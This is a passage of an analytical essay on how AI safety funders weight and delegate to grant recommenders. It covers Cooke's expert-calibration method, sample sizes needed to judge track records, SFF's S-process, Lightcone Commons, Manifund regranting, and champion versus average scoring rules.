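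Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, checked half of Clemen's results and confirmed them, but objected to the technique because removing a question favours the experts who got it wrong over those who got it right. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with two experts who give a coin an 80% and a 20% chance of landing heads. After five heads and five tails, they have done equally well and each deserve half the weight. Removing one of the tails makes the first expert look four times as good, so the pool gives tails a 32% chance instead of 50% when it predicts the removed toss. Removing a head lowers the chance it gives heads in the same way, so the pool always gives the removed result too low a probability.

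The bias is real, and some of it remains when the analyst removes a fifth of the questions instead of one, so the 26 out of 33 result is a little more impressive. But the bias is large only when one question can change the weights a lot. Colson and Cooke say that removing a single question can change an expert's statistical accuracy by a factor of three or more. A funder with ten calibration questions will have the same instability in the weights it actually uses.

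Colson and Cooke also found large differences between the scores that Lin and Cheng reported and those from Cooke's software, so some of the disagreement may come from coding errors. For his reply to Clemen, Cooke ran a different test on 13 older studies with at least 16 questions each. He set the weights using half of the questions and predicted the other half, then swapped the halves. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke puts the probability of this happening by luck at 0.12%, but that is the probability of 21 or more wins. The probability of 20 or more is about 0.5%, and even that is too low because the two comparisons within a study share the same experts.

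*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) later extended the 33 studies to 49, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. Performance weights did better than equal weights on held-out questions in 42 of the 49 studies, but their statistical accuracy was again lower, averaging 0.43 compared with 0.54.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether some experts are consistently better than others or just lucky. They shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel to create imaginary experts with no consistent skill, and repeated this 1,000 times per study. The real panel's average statistical accuracy was in the top 5% of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three or so expected if the differences between experts were noise. They estimate that the differences might be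 pure noise in about a fifth of the studies.

This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others at stating their uncertainty, at least within one session of similar questions. Cooke and colleagues argue that it also refutes the view that equal weights are at least as good as weights based on track record, but that doesn't follow. Experts can differ in skill while the analyst has too little data to turn the differences into useful weights, which is the usual explanation of the forecast combination puzzle.

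The same data suggest that asking for distributions matters more than weighting them. Cooke and colleagues found that the median of an equally weighted pool of the experts' distributions had an error about 32% smaller than the average of their medians. Performance weights, apparently set with the same questions, raised the improvement to 39%. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, but the medians of both pools were close to 200. A funder who ranks proposals by expected value won't get this benefit, because the mean of an equally weighted pool is the average of the individual means.

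Cooke took part in all three of the most favourable counts: 20 of 26, 26 of 33 and 42 of 49. The 49 studies include the 33, so the three counts aren't independent. In the largest test without him as an author, Eggstaff and colleagues (2014) tried every possible split in 62 studies, and the results favoured performance weights in 45. Their co-author Mazzuchi later worked with Cooke on the 49 studies. Even the critics used data from studies run with Cooke's method. Nobody in this dispute tested the weights on the quantities the experts had been hired to estimate.

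### Independent tests

Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, ran a small test while planning a clinical trial for motor neurone disease. Three consultants answered ten calibration questions alone and then again as a group, using a structured discussion method called SHELF. For each question, Williams and colleagues calculated Cooke's weights from the other nine. Cooke's weights gave the best central estimates, with a squared error of 14.7, against 18.8 for discussion and 26.6 for equal weights. On two measures that score the whole distribution, discussion did best, and Cooke's weights did about as well as equal weights.

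Cooke's method gave one of the consultants, Expert 1, no weight and split the weight almost evenly between the other two. Four of the questions asked for a number of people per 100,000 and the other six for a percentage, and Expert 1's answers to those four were far from everyone else's. Without those questions, Expert 1 would have had the largest weight, 45%. Expert 1 may simply have found the per-100,000 format confusing. Williams and colleagues also cite an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that it would take 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration.

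Cooke's p-value assumes that the questions are independent, but Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, points out that analysts often ask about the same quantity in several regions or years. A single surprise can then push many answers into the same bin and give a very low score to an expert whose individual probabilities were all reasonable. In Calleo's simulations, 5% of well-calibrated experts should have scored below 0.05. When the questions were strongly related, 14% did with ten questions and 68% did with a hundred. This could easily happen to alignment recommenders. If AI progress is faster than expected for a year, a recommender may miss several forecasts for the same reason.

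Related questions also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. A test with thirty independent questions detected overconfidence 65% of the time in an expert whose ranges were about two-thirds of the correct width. When the questions were fairly strongly related, a test that allowed for this detected the same expert's overconfidence only 34% of the time.

Calleo also compared the weights directly, using panels of eight simulated experts and 20 calibration questions. On new questions, Cooke's standard weights, with the optimised cutoff, had an error between 6% lower and 1% higher than equal weights. Without the cutoff, the error was 16% to 19% lower. This setting is about as favourable to Cooke's weights as possible, because the experts differed in skill and those differences carried over fully to the new questions. The results still suggest that a funder who uses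 Cooke's method should keep everybody in the pool rather than apply the cutoff, which can leave the decision to one or two people. Correcting the scores for related questions made them fairer to the experts but didn't improve the forecasts.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) tried a similar idea on AI models, which matters for funders who use AI recommenders. The models answered multiple-choice exam questions by giving a probability for each option. Zheng and Zhang used a fifth of the questions to set each model's weight in each subject, then tested the models' combined answers on the rest. With three leading models of similar ability, weighting raised accuracy on the harder of the two exams from 86.0% with equal averaging to 88.0%, and made almost no difference on the easier one. With seven models of mixed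 ability, it raised accuracy on the harder exam from 83.8% to 87.8%.

But the best single model in the mixed panel scored 88.0% alone. The weights mostly kept weaker models from lowering the pool's score, and a funder could have got the same result by consulting only the best model. Zheng and Zhang call their weights "Cooke-style", although they score each answer separately, a practice Cooke criticizes with his weather example. Still, a model can cheaply answer hundreds of calibration questions, so getting a decent sample is much easier for AI recommenders than for busy people.

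### Telling skill from luck

A funder might prefer to skip the calibration questions and look at how each recommender's past grants turned out. This would take fairly few grants if their true value were easy to observe and the recommenders' errors were normally distributed. Weights of 20% for Ana, 20% for Ben and 60% for Cho are best if their errors are independent and Cho's error variance is a third of Ana's and Ben's. With about 13 past grants each, a difference that large would be twice its standard error.

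When a few grants produce most of the good, the funder needs many more grants to tell a better recommender from an ordinary one. If one in twenty of the ordinary recommender's grants is a hit, as before, and one in ten of the better one's, each hit doubles the odds that a recommender is the better kind, and each miss lowers them by about 5%. For a recommender who is better, the evidence reaches twenty to one in favor of that after about 145 grants on average.

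A recommender's average return is even harder to estimate than their hit rate, because hits differ in size. Let p be the hit rate and c the standard deviation of the hits' value divided by their average value, and count misses as worthless. After n grants, the standard error of the average return, as a fraction of the true average, is

√[((1 + c²)/p − 1) / n].

With p = 0.05, c = 0 and ten grants, this is 1.38, so the uncertainty is larger than the quantity the funder wants to measure. The table shows how many grants various comparisons would need. The first two rows assume a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

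| What the funder wants to know | Grants needed |
|---|---|
| Whether a recommender's hit rate is 10% and not a known norm of 5% | 150–200 |
| Which of two recommenders has the 10% rate and which the 5% | about 340 each |
| A 5% recommender's average return, with a standard error of 25%, if all hits are equally valuable | about 300 |
| The same, if c = 2 | about 1,600 |

Even the easiest of these would take 15 years or more at ten grants a year. That also assumes the grants are independent evidence, which they often aren't. Four Manifund recommenders backed Timaeus, for example, so its success improves all four of their records.

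Some recommenders will look excellent by luck. Suppose a funder has twenty ordinary recommenders who each make ten grants, and each grant has a 5% chance of being a hit. The chance that at least one recommender gets two or more hits is 83%, and that person will seem to have at least four times the normal hit rate. A funder who gives most of the weight to the recommender with the best record will therefore often be rewarding luck.

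Knowing how common good recommenders are helps to correct for this. Suppose one recommender in ten is better than ordinary, and that after ten grants each, Cho has two hits and Ana and Ben have none. Two hits are 2.6 times as likely from a better recommender as from an ordinary one, which raises the probability that Cho is better from 10% to 22%. The best estimate of Cho's hit rate is then 6.1%, compared with a raw rate of 20%, and the best estimate for Ana and Ben is 5.3% each. If the funder weights the recommenders in proportion to these estimates, Cho's share rises from 33% to just under 37%, and Q beats P by about 0.02 points.

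## Delegating the budget to recommenders

A funder who can't learn much from track records can still decide directly how much money to trust each recommender with. The most elaborate method is the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)'s S-process. The S stands for simulation. According to SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, recommenders and the funder can try out many hypothetical delegations before settling on one.

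### How the S-process divides the money

The process uses marginal value functions, which are curves that show how much good the next dollar does once a project has received a given amount. The curves normally slope down, because a project spends its first money on whatever matters most, and SFF's software doesn't allow them to slope up.

1. Each recommender declares any conflicts of interest, studies the applications and draws a curve for each proposal they might support.
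2. The funder draws a curve for each recommender, showing how much good the next dollar does in that person's hands.
3. The software takes a small amount, say $1,000, and assigns it to the recommender whose curve is highest at that point. The money goes to the proposal that is then highest on that recommender's own curves, counting what everyone has already given it. The software repeats this until the budget runs out.
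4. The recommenders look at the result, read each other's notes, discuss their biggest disagreements and redraw their curves. The funder follows the discussion and redraws the curves for the recommenders, and the software runs again.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) says that in the third step, recommenders take turns distributing money according to their own curves. The funder's curves for the recommenders were already part of the design in the fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement*, which describes funders adjusting a separate curve for deferring to each recommender.

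In the running example, suppose the funder values the first dollar given to Ana or Ben at 10 and the first dollar given to Cho at 8. Each curve falls in a straight line to zero at $200,000. The first $80,000 all goes to Ana and Ben, because their curves don't fall to 8 until they have $40,000 each. From then on the software keeps the three curves level. If λ is the level they have reached, a recommender whose first dollar is worth v has received 200,000(1 − λ/v). The three amounts add up to $200,000 when

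3 − λ(1/10 + 1/10 + 1/8) = 1,

which gives λ ≈ 6.15.

| Recommender | Value of first dollar | Money received | Share | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | $76,900 | 38.5% | P |
| Ben | 10 | $76,900 | 38.5% | R |
| Cho | 8 | $46,200 | 23.1% | Q |

The last column assumes that each recommender values every dollar a project receives, up to $100,000, as much as the first. Ana then gives everything to P, Ben gives everything to R, and Cho gives everything to Q. No project reaches $100,000, so nobody moves on to a second choice.

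Equal weighting would have paid for R and P in full and given Q nothing. Here all three get something, but none is fully funded. That may be a bad result if Q needs a researcher for a full year, since $46,200 could then be worth much less than 46% of the project. The curves can't represent this, because the dollars that complete a budget would have to be worth more than the earlier ones, and the software doesn't allow a curve to rise. Recommenders who see such a result in the simulation have to resolve it by talking to each other.

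Discussion between recommenders can change the allocation a lot. Suppose Cho convinces Ben that Q deserves a 7 instead of a 2, which puts it ahead of R on Ben's list. Q now gets its full $100,000, of which Ben pays $66,700 and Cho $33,300. Their remaining money goes to R, which gets only $23,100. P still gets $76,900. The funder hasn't changed any recommender's curve, and Cho still controls only 23% of the money.

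The S-process also avoids a problem with averaging scores, which gives more influence to recommenders who use bigger numbers. If Cho doubled every score, Cho's money would go to the same places, because only the comparison between Cho's own curves matters.

This method handles near-duplicate recommenders less well. If a fourth recommender joins who agrees with Cho about everything, and the funder gives them the same curve as Cho, the two receive $33,300 each and Q's total rises from $46,200 to $66,700. The effect is milder than under plain averaging, where the duplicate moved Q from last place to first. If the funder notices the duplication, they can correct it exactly by making both curves reach zero at $100,000 instead of $200,000.

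### Where the funder's curves come from

The funder's curves for Ana, Ben and Cho are weights, and the funder chose the 10, 10 and 8 by judgement, without a measured record. The software calculates the consequences of those numbers very precisely, which can make the result look better founded than it is. For Q to get its full $100,000 with everyone's views of the proposals unchanged, the funder would have to value Cho's first dollar at 15. Running more simulations can't show whether 8 or 15 is closer to the truth.

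Unlike the weights in an average, these weights also change with the size of the budget. With $80,000 to give away, the funder would give Cho nothing. With $400,000, Cho's share would be 31%, and with $600,000, all three recommenders would reach the end of their curves and receive equal amounts. This makes sense if recommenders run out of good ideas. Ana's fourth-best grant may well be worse than Cho's best, even if Ana is the better judge. The funder therefore has to estimate both how good each recommender's best recommendations are and how quickly the rest get worse.

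Lightcone Commons is a 2026 platform that opens the S-process to more funders. Its founder, Oliver Habryka, suggests that a funder who doesn't already trust any of the recommenders should spend about ten hours reading their evaluations and watching their debates. A funder who brings their own recommender could finish in two or three hours. Choosing projects directly would take about 50 hours.

Ten hours is enough to learn how a recommender thinks, and perhaps to catch some bad arguments. Habryka also tells recommenders that discussion helps funders judge how closely a recommender's priorities match their own. A funder should look for this match where a disagreement is about values. As a test of accuracy, though, it has the same weakness as Abramowitz and Mattei's method of rating experts by agreement. A donor who learned about alignment from the same few blogs as the recommenders may mistake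 shared errors for good judgement.

The organisers of the Survival and Flourishing Fund also weight the recommenders before anyone draws a curve, by dividing the money into tracks. In 2026, the fund planned to distribute $10 million to $20 million through six recommenders on its main track, and $2 million to $4 million through each of two smaller tracks with three recommenders each. That is $1.7 million to $3.3 million per recommender on the main track and $0.7 million to $1.3 million on the others, although all the recommenders can consider the same applications.

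### Splitting the bill between funders

SFF has sometimes had more than one funder. In the second half of 2023 its recommenders advised both Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology. Lightcone Commons is meant for many more funders, who can join or leave until shortly before a round ends.

When there are many funders, each has a reason to wait for the others. Lightcone Commons contrasts this with investing, where everyone wants to be first to invest in a good company because early money buys the most equity. A donor would rather go last, because if others pay for the projects everyone likes, the donor has more left for projects that only the donor cares about.

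Suppose two funders have $100,000 each. Both value a $100,000 alignment project at 5 per dollar. Each also has a favourite project that they value at 3 per dollar and the other values at nothing. The table shows what the first funder gets, in units of $100,000, if the funders split the cost when both are willing to pay.

| | Second funder pays | Second funder waits |
|---|---|---|
| First funder pays | 6.5 | 5 |
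| First funder waits | 8 | 3 |

Each funder would rather pay than lose the alignment project, but would most like the other to pay. If they behave alike and neither can tell what the other will do, the stable outcome is for each to wait about 43% of the time. Both then wait in 18% of cases, and the project gets nothing even though both consider it the best use of their money. Each funder gets about 5.9 on average, less than the 6.5 they would get by always splitting the cost.

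Lightcone Commons therefore has a rule for splitting the cost. Each recommender submits a "funding order", a list of which projects should get the next dollar and up to what amount. Funders submit one too, and can list recommenders as well as projects. When several people want to fund the same project or recommender, they share the cost in proportion to their total budgets until one of them no longer wants to contribute.

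Say funder A has a budget of $200,000 and would fund a project up to $100,000. Funder B has $100,000 and would fund the project up to $150,000.

| Part of the grant | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| First $100,000, split two to one | $66,700 | $33,300 |
| Next $50,000, which only B wants to fund | $0 | $50,000 |
| Total | $66,700 | $83,300 |

B pays more than A despite having half as much money, because B thinks the project can make good use of the extra $50,000. Lightcone Commons can recalculate everyone's payments at once whenever a funder changes their order or budget.

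Recommenders rank projects as if they were the only funder in the round, so they can include popular projects without working out who else will fund them. Habryka advises them to list far more projects than they expect to have money for, since others will often cover part of the cost of their first choices.

### Holding back inside the mechanism

The rule reduces the cost of going first, but A can still gain by lying. Suppose the project is at the top of B's order and A claims not to want it. B then spends $100,000 on it. A sees no value in funding the project beyond the first $100,000, so A loses nothing and has $66,700 more to spend elsewhere. B has no money left, and the project gets $50,000 less than if A had been honest.

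A can also cheat by understating its budget. If A brings only $100,000 into the round and gives away the rest privately, A and B split the first $100,000 equally. A's payment falls to $50,000 and B's rises to $100,000.

Holding back can also backfire. In the version of the running example where Ben rates Q at 7, suppose Cho pretends that Q is worth less than R, hoping that Ben will pay for Q. Ben's $76,900 then goes to Q and Cho's $46,200 goes to R, which leaves Q $23,100 short of its full amount. Cho thinks Q is more than twice as good as R, so the trick makes things worse by Cho's own standards. Holding back helps only when someone else has enough money to fill the gap and will fill it.

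Lightcone Commons limits this through visibility and commitment. By default, every funder and recommender can see the recommenders' funding orders. At the end of a round, all funders lock in their amounts and orders, and if one of them changes anything, the others get a chance to respond. The round closes only when everyone has approved their final grants, so A can't quietly withdraw at the last minute and leave B to pay. If funders keep making changes in response to each other without settling, Habryka will arrange a compromise or remove a funder, though he thinks he is very unlikely to need to. Funders then have two months to pay, and Lightcone Commons permanently bars anyone who doesn't.

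According to thezvi, people can game the S-process to some extent, but only in ways that are obvious to the others, and SFF is unusually good at shutting out those who try. This view deserves weight because thezvi has four rounds of experience, but participants can only report the gaming they noticed. If A gives a project a low cap for strategic reasons, it looks the same as honest doubt about the project, and one round probably isn't enough to tell them apart. A pattern might show up after several rounds, particularly if A keeps doubting projects that B likes. Such patterns are harder to spot when the participants keep changing, as SFF's recommenders do and Lightcone Commons' funders may.

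The rule also applies only to money inside the round. A recommender who expects a large foundation to fund a project anyway still has a good reason to leave it out, because the grant would mostly free up the foundation's money. Lightcone Commons can reduce this problem by bringing in more of the large donors. The tentative list for its first round included about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds many of Coefficient Giving's grants. It also included $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that others put in another $10 million. The others had tentatively offered about $14 million. Tallinn's condition directly addresses the waiting problem, because the others can't leave him to pay for everything.

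Lightcone Commons has since decided the first round's grants and published a report on them, but the grants are too recent to show whether its recommenders chose well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was due to pay its 2026 grants even later. It planned to announce its main-round recommendations in September, pay those grants by the end of the year, and pay grants from its themed rounds by the end of March 2027.

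### Regrantors who decide alone

Manifund gives each regrantor a budget instead of combining their curves, and a regrantor can make a grant without persuading the others. For 2025, Manifund offered budgets of at least $100,000, mainly for grants of $5,000 to $50,000 to early-stage projects. In the end, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million.

| | SFF main track, 2026 | Lightcone Commons, first round | Manifund, 2025 |
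|---|---|---|---|
| Recommenders | 6 | at least 7 | 13 |
| Money | $10–20 million planned | $15–25 million expected | $2 million |
| Time expected from each | 30 hours | at least 60–80 hours | ideally 5 hours or more a month |
| Who decides | funder and recommenders, through the simulation | funders and recommenders, through their orders | one regrantor |
| Speed | six to eight months for a round | decision about two months after the deadline | payment within a week of a recommendation, when needed |

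The speed matters most for small, urgent projects, such as one whose researcher needs computing time this month. Lightcone Commons hopes to move to monthly rounds in early 2027 and to cut the average wait for a decision to two or three weeks. It also lets funders give some people budgets for immediate grants, much like Manifund's.

Speed also gets around the waiting problem. A regrantor who makes the first offer to an unknown researcher doesn't need to guess what other funders will do, because those funders haven't heard of the researcher yet. Manifund tells regrantors to look for "local" grants, which are opportunities they know about through their own contacts but large funders don't. It is less keen on grants to organisations that have already raised $1 million or more, since those should be able to raise money elsewhere. Regrantors don't always follow this advice. According to Manifund's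 public list of grants, four regrantors gave a total of $135,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the well-known forum LessWrong.

Manifund looks for regrantors with good taste in people and projects, including a record of spotting good opportunities early. It also wants them to have time to search for grants, and it tries to cover different places and research areas. It mostly avoids existing grantmakers, who can already direct money to the projects they like. Several of the 2025 regrantors, including Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, had received Manifund grants themselves.

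Manifund said another $2 million in 2026 would pay for 10 to 15 regrantors with $100,000 each, plus top-ups for those making exciting grants. With $5 million, it would give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each. That adds up to $4 million, which leaves $1 million for top-ups.

A regrantor's weight therefore grows if Manifund likes what they do. Manifund compares this to a prediction market, where good forecasters gain money and so gain influence. The comparison is too generous, because a prediction market pays out when the answer is known, but Manifund has to decide on a top-up while the research is still going on. The top-up is another weight that Manifund sets by judgement, although it has some grants to inspect when doing so.

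Regrantors can also influence the evidence by which Manifund later judges them. Manifund thinks that public comments by Evan Hubinger and Ryan Kidd, two of the regrantors who backed Timaeus, probably helped it raise money from SFF, so the SFF funding isn't a fully independent check on their judgement.

### Part-time or professional grantmakers

Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. This is its reply to donors who see little reason to give money to part-time grantmakers when full-time specialists already exist. The falling curves in the S-process rest on the same reasoning. Suppose a professional's first dollar is worth 10 and the curve falls in a straight line to zero at $10 million. After $8 million of grants, the professional's next dollar is worth only 2, so a part-timer whose first dollar is worth 4 would be a better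 choice for the next grant, and that part-timer can be a much worse grantmaker overall.

The argument depends on how steeply the professional's curve falls, and nobody has measured that. If a professional has to turn away excellent projects for lack of money, the curve is still high, so the part-timer needs to be very good. Manifund's case is stronger where professionals never see the opportunity. Longview, a philanthropic advisory organisation, rarely considers grants below $200,000, which is far more than Rob Long needed.

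Part-timers may also give each dollar more attention than the label suggests. A Manifund regrantor who spends five hours a month giving away $100,000 over a year grants about $1,700 per hour of work. An SFF recommender on the main track who works the expected 30 hours is responsible for $56,000 to $111,000 per hour. Even if SFF's recommenders work three times as long as expected, Manifund's regrantors spend at least ten times as long on each dollar. But the regrantors also make smaller grants, which need more work per dollar.

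Part-timers lack a wide view of the alternatives. A recommender who has read 200 applications has some idea what else the money could fund, while a regrantor who funds a former colleague may have compared the project with only two or three others. Relying on personal contacts also favours applicants who already know a regrantor. Manifund can spread its budgets across different cities and fields, but applicants outside all of those networks are still at a disadvantage.

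A grantmaker who decides alone also has no second reader. *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* describes how one grantmaker sorted more than 100 applications for work on AI systems that accept correction. In initial notes, the grantmaker judged about 75% of them not promising, and thought only those that might be either very promising or an attempt at a trick were worth significant time. This is a sensible way for one person to handle so many applications, but if the grantmaker misunderstands an unusual proposal on first reading, there may be nobody else to catch the mistake.

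Regrantors who decide alone may still rely heavily on other people. Joel Becker was the only regrantor behind a $150,000 grant to Lyptus Research, an early-stage AI safety group in Sydney. On Manifund's page for the grant, he describes his view of the team as "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues". Their knowledge probably improved the decision, but regrantors who ask the same colleagues will also tend to adopt their mistakes.

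The worry about harmful grants is harder to answer, because one person's approval is enough to fund a bad project. Young (2026) suspects in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* that AI safety may be returning to the "freewheeling regranting" of 2022. The Future Fund, a foundation financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave many individuals budgets to regrant before FTX collapsed that November. Young leaves aside the fraud at FTX and asks which grants did the most harm and what Lightcone Commons could do better.

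In the comments, Young wants a way to report concerns about others in the field, but worries that it could have a chilling effect. Austin Chen, one of Manifund's early regrantors, suggests an "AI safety court" that could rule on allegations. Either might help a regrantor who has known an applicant for a week and can't find out what others learned about them years ago.

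## Funding what one recommender champions or what the average favours

In the running example, equal weighting gave Q nothing, while delegation gave it $46,200, all from Cho. If Ana and Ben cut their scores for Q to zero, its average falls from 4.0 to 3.0, but Cho's money still goes to Q. Averaging therefore favours projects that most recommenders like fairly well, while delegation favours projects that one recommender likes very much. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) wants to favour the second kind. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the S-process generally favours projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund".

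### Both rules in one round

SFF used both rules to recommend $34.33 million in that round. Twelve recommenders in three tracks directed most of the money through their own curves. The software also averaged all twelve recommenders' curves, scaled to give each person equal influence, and allocated money using the result as if it came from a thirteenth recommender. This Synthetic Mean Recommender accounted for $3.58 million, about 10% of the total.

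| Organisation | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track | Synthetic mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $286,000 | $47,000 | $48,000 | $402,000 | $783,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |

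FAR AI, a non-profit that does technical safety research, got almost three-quarters of its money from the mean. MIRI, one of the oldest organisations in the field, got 97% from the Freedom Track and nothing from the mean. Money from the mean was also spread less widely than the recommenders' combined money. Only 31 of the 88 grants on SFF's list include any money from the mean, and the first three organisations in the table received 42% of it. Another 30 grants came entirely from a single track.

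The round is weak evidence that the average recommender liked FAR AI and saw little in MIRI, because the recommenders' budgets were very unequal. MIRI's supporters happened to be on the Freedom Track, where three recommenders directed $13.99 million, or $4.7 million each, compared with $2.5 million each on the Main Track and $0.6 million each on the Fairness Track. SFF doesn't publish each recommender's share, so MIRI may have had one champion or three.

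Each allocation also depends on the others. Once the Freedom Track had put $1.56 million into MIRI, the next dollar there was worth less on every recommender's curve, including the mean's. On its own, the mean might have allocated a large sum to MIRI. Some recommenders may also have relied on the mean to fund FAR AI and spent their own money elsewhere. Two of the six Main Track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, also run MIRI, so they presumably had to stay out of its evaluation.

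SFF's matching pledges further complicate the comparison. Applicants could agree to receive part of their funding only if they raised more from others, and the software gave them a higher evaluation if they agreed. MIRI's matching pledge is for $1,392,000, and it has to raise one dollar for each dollar it claims. FAR AI's is for $719,000, and it has to raise four dollars for each dollar it claims.

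The 2024 results are another reason for caution, because the organisations that the average favours seem to change from year to year. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, FAR AI got only $37,000 of its $383,000 from the mean in 2024. The Future Society, a policy organisation, got all of its $97,000 from the mean that year, but in 2025 it got all of its $336,000 from the Freedom Track.

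A different budget would also have changed the grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports a simulation with another $5 million, which adds $250,000 for FAR AI and $30,000 for MIRI. The charity behind Manifund, which isn't on the list of 2025 grants, would have received $580,000. SFF could separate the effects of the two rules by running the software twice on the same curves, once with the whole budget going through the mean and once with none of it.

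### Why venture capitalists back champions

The argument for champions is that a few projects produce most of the good, and a committee would reject many of them. Venture capitalists often reason this way. *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* (Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the 55 largest American venture capital firms and got answers from 35. For seed investments, the earliest stage, 60% of the firms let one partner go ahead regardless of what the others thought, and another 30% did so unless somebody vetoed the investment. At the next stage, the share using a champion rule fell to 20%, and more firms required a majority or a consensus.

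Returns also differ by stage. At least three-quarters of the seed investments in the data returned nothing, while the top 1% returned at least 125 times the money invested. In the latest-stage rounds, the top 1% returned at least 20 times.

Malenko and colleagues also explain how a committee could miss the best companies. In their model, a company's value is the sum of many characteristics, such as its team, technology and market. Each partner sees one characteristic perfectly and knows nothing specific about the others. If the characteristics have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values aren't vanishingly rare, an enormous total usually comes from one exceptional characteristic and many ordinary ones. Only one partner then sees anything special, so the majority votes no.

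In their numerical example, five partners make 25 investments. The chance that at least one returns ten times the money is 55.7% if an investment needs only one vote and 20.2% if it needs a majority. They acknowledge that treating the characteristics as independent exaggerates the gap. The result also relies on partners adjusting their standards, because a partner who knows one yes is enough should set a higher bar for saying yes. *Catching outliers*, a later version of the paper by Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, keeps the main conclusion that the champion rule is best if values are sufficiently heavy-tailed and that more consensus is better otherwise.

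But this is an argument against yes/no votes, and it doesn't show that champions beat an average of scores. If the partners in the basic model could honestly share what they had seen, they would add up the characteristics they knew instead of voting, and adding scores ranks projects in the same order as averaging them. An average can pick out a project with one spectacular strength if the scale goes high enough. If Cho thought Q was worth 50, its average would be 17.7 and it would easily come first. On a scale that stops at 10, its average would be only 4.3 and it would come behind R. So a funder who worries about missing outliers could start by removing the upper limit on scores.

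*How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?* (Fitzgerald and Ray, 2025) directly compares champions and averages, using the internal scores of a large American start-up accelerator. The accelerator chose companies by their average score after a second interview. Fitzgerald and Ray worked out which companies it would have chosen by the highest single score, and compared the 48 chosen only by average score with the 63 that would have been chosen only by highest score.

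Companies the average favoured were 11 percentage points less likely to go out of business than those a champion favoured, but their later valuations were about 32% lower. The valuation difference is significant only at the 10% level and is based on the 79 companies with a recorded valuation. These results fit the theory that choosing by average avoids failures, while choosing by champion finds bigger successes. But they are weak evidence about outliers, because the analysis compares mean log valuations and doesn't count how many companies became huge.

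The comparison is also biased in favour of the average, because the accelerator invested in the 48 companies and turned down the 63. Its money and advice may explain some of the difference in survival. The champions' picks reached their higher valuations without that help, which makes the result somewhat more impressive.

In the first round of the same study, judges scored written applications without talking to each other, and those who shared a founder's gender, ethnicity or university gave scores 8–11% higher. Their scores also predicted success less well. The bias disappeared in later rounds, when the judges interviewed founders together and discussed them before scoring. A rule that funds a proposal based on its highest score is especially vulnerable to this favouritism, and recommenders in a field as small as alignment often know the applicants.

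Some research funders also have champion rules. Denmark's Villum Foundation has given reviewers a "golden ticket" that lets each one fund a proposal regardless of the other scores. Programme directors at ARPA-E, the US government's agency for high-risk energy research, can choose proposals that reviewers rated poorly. These examples show that champion rules are workable in science. It is harder to establish whether they pick better research, because funders mostly see proxies for the research's value.

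### Why the highest score is usually too high

Venture capital partners in the model disagree because each knows something different. Recommenders may instead disagree because they are all making noisy guesses about the same thing, in which case the highest score mostly reflects the largest overestimate. Suppose six recommenders score a project, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s. The highest of the six errors will be 1.27s on average. A funder who believes the most enthusiastic recommender will therefore be disappointed on average, even though every recommender is unbiased, an effect decision theorists call the optimizer's curse.

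If all projects have six scores, the highest scores are all too high by the same amount on average, so this overstatement doesn't affect the ranking. But the highest score is also noisier, with an error variance of 0.42s² compared with 0.17s² for the average of all six, so ranking projects by it is about as accurate as averaging only 2.4 recommenders. The overstatement matters when some projects have more scores than others, or when the funder is deciding whether to spend the money at all. With two scores, the higher one is too high by only 0.56s on average, so a project that more people read has an unfair advantage.

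Delegation avoids comparing one person's numbers with another's, but it doesn't avoid the curse. A recommender who picks the best of 200 applications is also selecting for overestimates. If the applications were all equally good, the winner's score would be too high by about 2.7s.

The remedy is to pull each score towards the average. Let proposals' true values have mean m and variance t², and let a score x equal the true value plus an independent error with variance s². If the funder's estimate is m + b(x − m), its average squared error is

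(1 − b)²t² + b²s².

The first term comes from pulling too hard and the second from trusting the noise. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

b = t² / (t² + s²).

A single score can be adjusted for its reliability by multiplying its distance from the average by that reliability. The nine scores in the running example average 4.4. If Cho's scores have the reliability of 0.34 that Erosheva and colleagues found for single NIH reviews, Cho's 9 for Q becomes 4.4 + 0.34 × 4.6, or about 6.0.

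That would be the right estimate if Cho were the only person who had scored Q. Ana and Ben gave it a 1 and a 2, and the funder should use that information too. With several independent scores, the estimate becomes

m + Σkᵢ(xᵢ − m) / (1 + Σkᵢ), where kᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)

and pᵢ is the reliability of recommender i's score. If everyone has a reliability of 0.34, the estimates are 4.8 for R, 4.4 for P and 4.2 for Q, in the same order as the plain averages. The table shows what happens if Cho is more reliable on Q and nothing else changes.

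| Reliability of Cho's score for Q | Best estimate for Q | Q's rank |
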